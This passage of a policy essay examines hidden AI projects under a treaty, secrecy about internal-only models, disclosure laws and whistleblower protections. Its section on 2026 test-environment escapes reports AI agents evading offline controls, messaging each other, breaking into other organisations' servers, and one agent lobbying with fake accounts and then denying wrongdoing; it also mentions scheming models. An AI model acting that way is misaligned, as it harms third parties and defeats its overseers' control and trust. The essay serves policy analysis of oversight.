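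The number of hidden chips matters almost as much. When readers discussed it in July, the group's median estimate for a hidden project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times what the branch assumes. The group says this estimate did not account for the chance of detection, which might stop the larger efforts. Astral Codex Ten gives a wait of "somewhere north of a decade" for a hidden share of 1.5%, slightly above the top of the 80% interval. By the formula, a project with that share would wait that long only if *a* were nearer 2/3.

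Diverting half a million chips is plausible. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had already moved more than that into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. In one of the cases behind the estimate, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. At the MIRI draft's 2025 price, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s. But the Chinese government may know where the smuggled chips are, and could choose to declare them under a treaty. Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

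The scenario also assumes that governments keep getting better at detecting cheating. By 2040 they are very confident that no hidden project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors. Without those, the group still thinks a project of this size would very likely be discovered, but is less sure. Relying on a technology that doesn't exist yet is a slight weakness in the plan, although a decade of research by expert-level AI is a fair reason to expect some surprising inventions.

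### Published algorithms

Under Plan A, AI companies have to publish almost everything about how they train their models, and a hidden project could read it all. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it thinks algorithms would leak anyway, and because publication lets outsiders check whether a company is being reckless. Publication should also make companies less willing to spend money on new algorithms, since rivals could copy them at once. The group would prefer progress to come from adding chips, which a hidden project can't get from published research.

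Some readers were unconvinced. One argued that a company would still profit from being first, even if it had to publish. Another member of the group has apparently accepted much of this point, saying on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

The opposite policy is to treat AI research like nuclear weapons design, with security clearances and heavy penalties for sharing it. The United States and China would place officials in each other's laboratories to monitor the work. But if a laboratory found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would learn the method, and each could use it in secret. Secrecy rules would keep the method from criminals and smaller states, but these two governments are the best placed to hide a project.

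A full halt avoids part of this problem. Kokotajlo thinks China's progress has depended heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. A halt should also slow a secret laboratory, which would have no new papers to copy.

All of these plans would be in trouble if dangerous AI became very cheap to train. Astral Codex Ten argues that if a university-sized cluster were enough, no deal between countries that distrust each other could work, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. That is one reason Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two.

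### When AI does the research

Monitoring 500 researchers won't help much if a hidden laboratory uses AI systems instead. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than people, especially if they can run on consumer hardware. They also don't defect and take documents with them, as a human researcher might.

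Automating research, however, doesn't solve the shortage of chips and may make it worse. A secret project with a few hundred brilliant people could have as much talent as an open company, however little compute it had. If the researchers are AI models, a project with one two-hundredth of the compute can run only about one two-hundredth as many of them, and they have to share the chips with the experiments. So automated research would make a hidden project harder to detect, but its speed would depend more on how many chips it had hidden. Scher adds that governments could monitor AI models doing research more closely than human researchers, because fewer people would object over privacy or rights.

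The project's starting point may matter more. If, just before the deal, a government copied a model that could do most AI research, it would be much closer to AGI. Kokotajlo's group therefore wants a deal at least a year before AI can fully automate the coding in AI research, and preferably earlier. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in July that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, which leaves little time for diplomacy.

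### Cartels and countries outside the deal

A treaty doesn't bind a government that refuses to sign it. Under the draft agreement, the coalition would deny such countries AI chips and the equipment to make them, then impose sanctions and visa bans, and finally disrupt their projects by other means if necessary. These countries may not bother to hide their projects, since they have promised nothing, and open projects are easy to find. But if the coalition is willing to attack, these countries have the same reason to hide as a signatory that cheats.

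One critic asked the MIRI team what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. The question is worth taking seriously. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost a little over $300 million, which a large cartel could afford even with a hefty black-market mark-up. Cartels are also good at smuggling, and they control territory that inspectors would be reluctant to enter.

The team replied that few people know how to do frontier research, and that most of them would feel strong pressure from colleagues and governments not to do it for a cartel. It added that the coalition would crack down on chip smuggling, much as governments try to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. The first point seems stronger, because a cartel could buy stolen chips more easily than it could hire a few hundred specialists willing to hide in the jungle. But if AI takes over the research, the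 cartel might be able to use a stolen model instead, and its lack of scientists would matter less.

### Worn-out chips

A project that needs more than a decade may outlast its hardware. One reader of *AI 2040* thought that most AI chips fail after about five years, but the MIRI team knew of no good estimate.

Suppose a hidden project starts with 500,000 chips and can't replace any. If a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, it has about 174,000 left after ten years, or about 54,000 if a fifth fail. Either way, its work would be slowing down at the point when it was expected to produce results.

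The project could keep spares and run its chips gently, but both would reduce its initial computing power. It might also lose working chips if an official sold a few hundred on the black market or handed them in for a reward, or if a new minister found out about the project and wanted to end it. These risks add up over ten years, so a long wait hurts the project even if inspectors get no better at finding it.

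### Would frightened governments cheat?

Another reader of the scenario doubted that the United States or China would start a hidden project, because governments scared enough of AI to sign such a strict deal would also be scared of their own secret superintelligence. The reader also thought spies had a better than 70% chance of uncovering a hidden project, and that the other side would then very likely bomb it.

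The reply was that fear affects where governments set the limit more than whether they obey it. Whatever the limit, each side could gain an advantage by secretly going slightly over it. Two governments terrified of superintelligence might agree on a very low limit, and each might then decide that a slightly better model for breaking codes was worth the risk. The first reader answered that countries do sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating.

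These views partly concern different kinds of cheating. A government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone has little reason to build one in secret, but it could still want a secret model somewhat better than the permitted ones. Building that model would break the treaty without causing the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The danger is that the secret programme could build slightly more capable models each year, under officials who fear superintelligence less than the people who signed the treaty did.

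China might not be frightened. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues that a confident rising power, perhaps eight months behind in AI and ahead in robots, batteries and electricity, may see no need for one of the most intrusive deals in history. The group replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal, because the losing side usually does. That helps explain why one country might ask for an agreement, but the other might sign under pressure and secretly keep a project going in case the deal collapsed.

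Plan A would deter violations by leaving each country able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. Like MAIM, this would depend on detecting a violation. According to the critique, experts would probably disagree about the evidence, as if they couldn't agree on whether anyone had launched a missile. A government might reasonably hesitate to wreck two economies on that basis, and a country that wanted to cheat could count on this hesitation.

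A stricter ban could make a hidden project more valuable. The AI Futures Project thinks that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have many more. But if governments destroyed most of the world's chips and the factories that make them, as some readers proposed, the same 100,000 chips might be the most powerful cluster left. By 2040 its owner could have made algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

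The reader who had proposed dismantling the chip industry took the opposite view, arguing that a secret superintelligence would still need factories, robots and weapons to take over. In a world without advanced chips, it would have to build them from scratch, where satellites could see them. Under Plan A, robots and enormous data centres would already be there for it to use. Which ban is safer therefore depends on whether a hidden AI could do serious harm from a single building or would first have to build an army in the open.

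## What openly declared companies keep secret

The fourth premise of the openness argument is that a project known to exist has little of importance left to hide. Events at two of the best-known AI companies tested this premise in 2026. From May, AI agents inside OpenAI found ways around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and in July they broke into another company's servers. Anthropic then discovered that its models had been getting into other people's systems since April. The public knew nothing of this until one of the victims reported a break-in.

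### A famous company with a hidden model

In this threat model, the company is publicly known but keeps the dangerous step secret. It trains a model better than any on sale and uses it for AI research. The model helps build a better one, which speeds up the research again. Meanwhile, outsiders test, regulate and debate the older models they can buy.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, explains why a company might keep its best models for internal use. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. It could give a company with a few hundred researchers the equivalent of tens of millions. Selling access would give competitors the same help. If the first company to reach AGI takes the whole market, a developer has good reason to withhold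 its best systems until it gets there.

Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes in particular. The model might be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and a company that used it for research would be letting it shape its own successors. Or the model might work perfectly, and the few people who control it could gain enormous economic and political power before anyone else knew enough to object.

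Models may also run with fewer restrictions inside a company than outside. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. An internal model might be able to read the company's code, change it and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, illustrates this with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is famous throughout the story. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release its latest model, Agent-2, and uses it and its successors to automate research. In July it sells a smaller, cheaper version of Agent-3. By September it has Agent-4, which does research far faster than people can and has goals of its own. The public learns of the danger only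 in October, when someone leaks a memo to the New York Times.

A delay in releasing models hides more progress as research speeds up. If a company releases its models six months late and research goes at an ordinary pace, outsiders are six months behind. If AI makes the company's research ten times as fast, they miss what would once have been five years of progress. A shortage of chips would probably make that much less than five years, since faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. Even so, a delay that is harmless today could become dangerous even if it stays the same length.

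Companies still sell their models because they need the revenue to pay for compute, and if Anthropic held back its best models for long, its customers would go to OpenAI. But a company can sell one model while its staff secretly use a better one, and the customers will help pay for the research.

### How long models stay inside

Companies rarely say when staff first started using a model, so evidence on how long they wait before release is fragmentary. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a tool that imitates people's voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues collected these examples, which are now old and may be unusual because they are the ones somebody chose to mention.

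In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically hears about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. Nobody seems to have measured this gap across companies since.

Anthropic published one result much faster, in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October, with no human input. Anthropic published it before the end of the month, so for up to two weeks outsiders didn't know that the company had a model that had overturned a central assumption of computer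 science.

OpenAI's AI had meanwhile found its own refutation, which the company released on 26 October. If two companies often reach the same point at about the same time, a hidden model may give its owner only a small lead over its closest rival.

Anthropic publicly announced Claude Mythos but withheld it from general release. The company said the model's coding ability could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was offering a preview to eight named companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations so that they could test and secure their own systems.

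Companies seem to have become less open in general. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The index grades companies on their flagship models, so a company could score very well while disclosing nothing about a better model it keeps in-house. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does consider internal use, and recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks before staff use a model widely "rather than after".

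### The test-environment escapes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on an internal server, and that on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the agents' messages, and testing resumed. Over the weekend of 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

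Hugging Face knew about the break-in to its systems before OpenAI, whose models carried it out. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. Its staff connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed the connection on 21 July.

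OpenAI also changed its description of the main model involved. In July it described "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it described an "internal-only research model" that it had not intended to release. Developers usually publish safety reports when they release a model, so this model might never have had a report.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs Georgetown's CSET, said the company should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, released their own investigation the same day.

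The July announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which Claude had got into the systems of three real organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, test machines that should have been offline had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest cases to April. The company started looking on 23 July, had found all three incidents a day later, and told the public on 30 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

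OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed more cases on 4 August. In the Institute's worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. It created fake accounts to lobby one of the people in charge, and when a bystander spotted the code, it denied that anything was wrong, according to Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.

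Neither company seems to have withheld the news once it understood what had happened. OpenAI went public two days after its alarm, and Anthropic six days after finding its cases. For most of the two or three months before that, their leaders apparently knew little more than the public did. A disclosure rule alone can't fix that, because developers can't report what they haven't noticed, and they may notice less as models do more of the work.

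The damage was limited. Anthropic's most serious case exposed several hundred rows of a company's database, and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. But a model that did a company's research for months would probably have more access than one being tested.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Companies have legitimate reasons for not publishing everything. A model is a file of numbers, and anyone who steals the file can run it without the developer's safeguards. Criminals would also like to use a model that finds software flaws better than nearly any person, so it makes sense to give defenders a head start.

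Members of an online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos even though Anthropic had limited its release. They used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and they located the model with the help of details from a data breach at another company. Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Disclosure can also hurt third parties. Anthropic initially held back most transcripts of its break-ins to protect the organisations involved.

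Competitors also learn from announcements, even ones that leave out the method. If a company reveals that its model can do most AI research, its rivals learn that this is possible and worth paying for. Other governments learned the same about the atomic bomb from Hiroshima.

### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI would make the race worse, because rivals would respond to each milestone by going faster, and the winner would be whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI most aggressively to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies have built, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project, even if the American public doesn't.

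He had also hoped that good people would get to AGI first and stop bad people from abusing it. Now he expects even good people to be tempted. For example, leaders who had made reckless decisions in secret might cling to power because they feared a trial.

Secrecy also leaves very few people to catch mistakes. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen staff to judge whether the newest systems are trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks openness could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. The top of that range looks optimistic, but OpenAI's experience supports the basic point. Some of its staff saw early signs of trouble in late May, and it took nearly two months for the right people to understand them.

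His claim about rivals is easier to doubt. It probably holds for Chinese developers, which are short of chips rather than motivation. It is less clearly true of a company like Meta, which could move more money into AI if it learned that a competitor had nearly automated its research. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in his new view.

He also concedes that AGI might be hard to train in secret if the model had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. It might have to, since Wu's plan for self-improving models at Alibaba begins with feedback from real users.

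### Disclosing capabilities without methods

Kokotajlo's compromise is to tell the public what a model can do without giving away the model. Once a company's systems reached an agreed score on certain tests, it would have to post the best results of its internal models. It would publish a safety case, a written argument that the system isn't endangering people, and let its own staff criticise it publicly. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company.

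The first two proposals survive most of the objections. A test score doesn't help anyone copy a model, though competitors learn from it what is possible and thieves might learn which model to steal. Scores are also becoming less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

Giving 10,000 people access is much riskier because each login gives thieves another chance to get in. One contractor's login apparently helped strangers reach Claude Mythos. Limiting access to a few dozen vetted groups like METR would be safer, but they would supply much less of the extra brainpower Kokotajlo wants.

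Stix and colleagues propose that companies tell even fewer people, describing a model's capabilities and safeguards only to selected staff and government agencies before using it internally. This would protect secrets better, but it would do little about Kokotajlo's fear that officials would help keep the secret. He argues that a president who already knew about a project would regard anyone who exposed it as a traitor.

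### Rules that reach internal models

Voluntary promises leave companies considerable discretion over what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, but did find a statement that the company would "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model posed a serious, unaddressed risk.

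Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have each set a threshold based on the compute used to train a model, so a model can cross it without ever going on sale.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers of any size |
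| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential risk summary every three months | Confidential risk summary every three months | General safety framework; detailed model report only for models on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Serious incidents at any point in a model's life |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
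| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The public doesn't see the quarterly summaries of these assessments. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish the assessments, but amendments in September 2025 made them confidential, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

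California officials can't easily check what they receive. Companies send summaries rather than test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independently verifying the summaries. Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define the word. A company could also retrain a model a little every day, count each change as too small to disclose, and have a very different system by the end of the quarter.

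The National Law Review explains that a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of the year, injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it under the deception clause, but that is debatable, so California may not have required anyone to report it. The state's first annual report to legislators on such incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

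New York's provisions are nearly identical, but they also require large developers to register with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years. Registration helps officials identify which companies to watch, though they already knew about companies as famous as OpenAI. It does not show which models a company runs internally.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but its rules less clearly cover unreleased models. The AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service for their "own use". Kwon and Casper think this covers most models that do real work inside a company. They also think the exemption for scientific research doesn't cover speeding up work on a commercial developer's next model. However, their reading concerns systems deployed in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in the United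 States.

The voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But for a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

The summer's escapes have become the first test of these limits. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) later relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.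 A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because the breaches happened during tests and the Act exempts research and testing before a model is sold or put into service. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is an awkward first case for the Commission because Kwon and Casper's argument is strongest for a model that the company already uses in its own work, whereas OpenAI was still testing the one that broke into Hugging Face. The Commission could therefore lose without settling whether a company may use an unreleased model to do its research while telling the Commission almost nothing about what that model can do.

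## Whistleblowing in open companies and in secret projects

A satellite can show that a building gives off 10 megawatts of heat, and sales records can show who bought the chips inside. But outsiders usually need someone who works there to tell them what the computers are for, what the models can do, or whether managers ignored a warning.

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, usually their own, to someone who might stop it. In a secret state project, the most important thing to report is that the project exists. OpenAI's existence is public, so its employees would instead report what a model had done or how managers had responded. A whistleblowing scheme that works well for them may do very little for people in a secret state laboratory.

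### Exposing a secret state project

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Governments would set up secure channels, some of them anonymous, for reporting hidden AI work. They could offer rewards like those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. They could also promise asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

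The SEC's formula doesn't suit a state project, because the reward comes out of a fine and a government running a secret laboratory is unlikely to pay one. Other governments would have to fund the reward themselves and announce the amount in advance.

Money may not be whistleblowers' main motive. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied a random sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% had some moral motive and 27% had a financial one, though only four had used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample includes only people who came forward and became famous, so it can't show how many others kept quiet or what would have changed their minds.

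Asylum deals with a more serious problem, which is that exposing a state secret can lead to prison or worse. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States could offer foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which it gives to informants. But a whistleblower has to leave the country first, preferably with their family, and a government can prevent this by confiscating passports or by letting a researcher travel only while the children stay at home.

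An anonymous channel helps less when few people know the secret. If only 40 people know about a project, investigators of a leak have only 40 suspects. Four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost it. Both had leaked American government secrets, and both went to prison.

### Small teams and fewer people

The size of the team matters even if nobody is caught. Suppose that *n* people understand what a project is for, and that each independently has a chance *q* of reporting it in a given year. Then:

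Chance that at least one person reports it = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Nobody knows *q* for a secret AGI project, so these values are only illustrative.

| People who understand the project | If each has a 0.1% chance per year | If each has a 0.01% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |

Aschenbrenner imagined a few hundred core researchers. If each of 300 people had a 0.1% chance a year of exposing the project, the chance of exposure within five years would be about 78%. If careful vetting made each person ten times less likely to talk, the chance would fall to about 14%.

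The formula includes only people who understand the project, because someone who thinks the building is used for a cloud service doesn't know there is anything to report. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample knew the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing. A project's leaders can keep most of the staff from learning that much by telling each group only what it needs to know.

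The median organisation in the sample had about 38,000 employees, which also suggests that small teams are harder to expose. But this is weak evidence, since large organisations have more wrongdoing to report and get more attention from journalists.

Automation would shrink the team further. If 30 people and many AI models could do the work of 300, the yearly chance of exposure in the first column would fall from 26% to 3%. The project would still need technicians to replace broken chips, but they might reasonably believe they worked in an ordinary data centre.

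A secret project is probably more exposed while recruiting. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, so the project has few people to choose from. A candidate who turns down a mysterious job offer may be able to report it, and hasn't been through the project's vetting. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters to catch people willing to join an illegal project. These would also make researchers suspicious of real offers.

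Someone would then have to check the tip, because people make mistakes and a rival government could plant a false report to get inspectors into a sensitive site. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. A tip that names a building is much more useful than a rumour if inspectors can get in. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit any site in a member country at short notice, with no right of refusal, though no country has ever used that power.

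### Two disputes at OpenAI

Employees of known companies are less likely to go to prison than those in secret projects, but they can lose a great deal of money. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo refused in 2024, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms.

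In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. They complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were legal. The dispute over OpenAI's exit terms helped persuade lawmakers to propose a federal bill, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

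The second dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said it had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

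The researchers disagree. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face break-in, even though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

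Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone was "left guessing where the line is".

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the dismissed employees allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, but a company that wanted to punish criticism could give the same explanation. Whichever account is true, other employees may say less to outside evaluators.

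The dispute quickly became political. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argued that it exposed the risks of self-policing, though Koch runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers and is not neutral. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

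### What the law protects

California and the European Union already protect some AI whistleblowers. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, has proposed federal protections.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblowing Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has explicitly covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 |
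| Who has protection | Employees, but only certain safety staff if the danger breaks no law | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of the law and catastrophic risks | Suspected breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to deal with serious dangers |
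| Whom they may tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers and internal investigators | Company channels, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and internal investigators |
| Main gaps | Contractors, lesser dangers and public disclosure | National security, contracts outside EU law, and possibly internal use of models | Unpaid testers, public disclosure and no explicit rule on equity |

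SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a danger that isn't illegal, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that only certain dangers count, such as AI helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however large.

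Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and tell their directors about reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, according to the text on FindLaw.

Contractors have none of these protections because legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. This omission is serious because companies often use contractors to test whether models are dangerous. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for a large developer, earns that much in about eleven minutes. A lawsuit would cost it more. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New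 AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that legislators had "winnowed down" the protections to certain staff and certain threats.

The European rules cover far more people, including colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Employees don't have to prove that a breach occurred, only that they had reasonable cause to believe it did. They can go public if the authorities fail to respond properly, usually within three months, or if they reasonably fear imminent harm. But Koivula and Koch, in the Future of Life Institute's guide to the AI Act, say it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. They also warn that countries have implemented the directive unevenly.

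The EU's AI Office has had its own reporting channel since November 2025. People with a professional connection to an AI developer can submit documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Office should confirm receipt within seven working days and normally report back within three months (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco could apparently use the channel, but would have to rely mainly on staying anonymous because the EU's protection against retaliation covers only working relationships under EU law.

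The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill some of the gaps in California's law. It would cover contractors and protect people who report a failure to deal with any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who won a retaliation case could get the job back, with double back pay. Companies couldn't use contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration.

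The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no later action. Twenty-two whistleblower and AI groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections a better chance of reaching a vote.

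Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want it to do more. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a silencing agreement against a whistleblower, but wouldn't punish the company for making employees sign one. Many employees don't know that such agreements are unenforceable, so the agreements can still silence them. The SEC already treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one case in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues also want the bill to explicitly ban taking back a whistleblower's equity, which is the threat Kokotajlo faced.

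Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects an employee who talks to METR. Both list the people an employee may safely tell as officials and people inside the company, and METR is an outside non-profit. The three researchers might not count as whistleblowers anyway, since by their own account they were doing normal safety work with outsiders. A law could protect employees who talk to approved evaluators by adding those evaluators to the list.

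The Hugging Face break-in also shows why the reporting threshold matters. An employee who had foreseen it might well have called it a substantial and specific danger, but would have had trouble arguing that it could cause $1 billion of damage. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. Lowering the $1 billion threshold would be sensible.

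### How much a reward would have to be

None of these three laws pays whistleblowers. If California copied the SEC's percentages, a maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million, far more than such a reward would have covered.

The EU could afford much larger rewards, since it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, the largest fine would be $390 million, and a reward at the SEC's rate of 10–30% would be $39 million to $117 million. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a higher percentage because they give up such lucrative careers, but advise keeping the reward below the fine so that a company and an employee can't profit by arranging a violation and splitting the money.

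Rewards don't remove the social consequences of whistleblowing, which discouraged at least 47% of the whistleblowers in one sample. Frontier AI is a small field, and a researcher who reports one employer may have trouble finding another. At least 57% of the sample suffered retaliation, but this may overstate the usual risk, because people who reported a problem quietly and got it fixed were less likely to become famous and be included.

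### If hidden projects are rare

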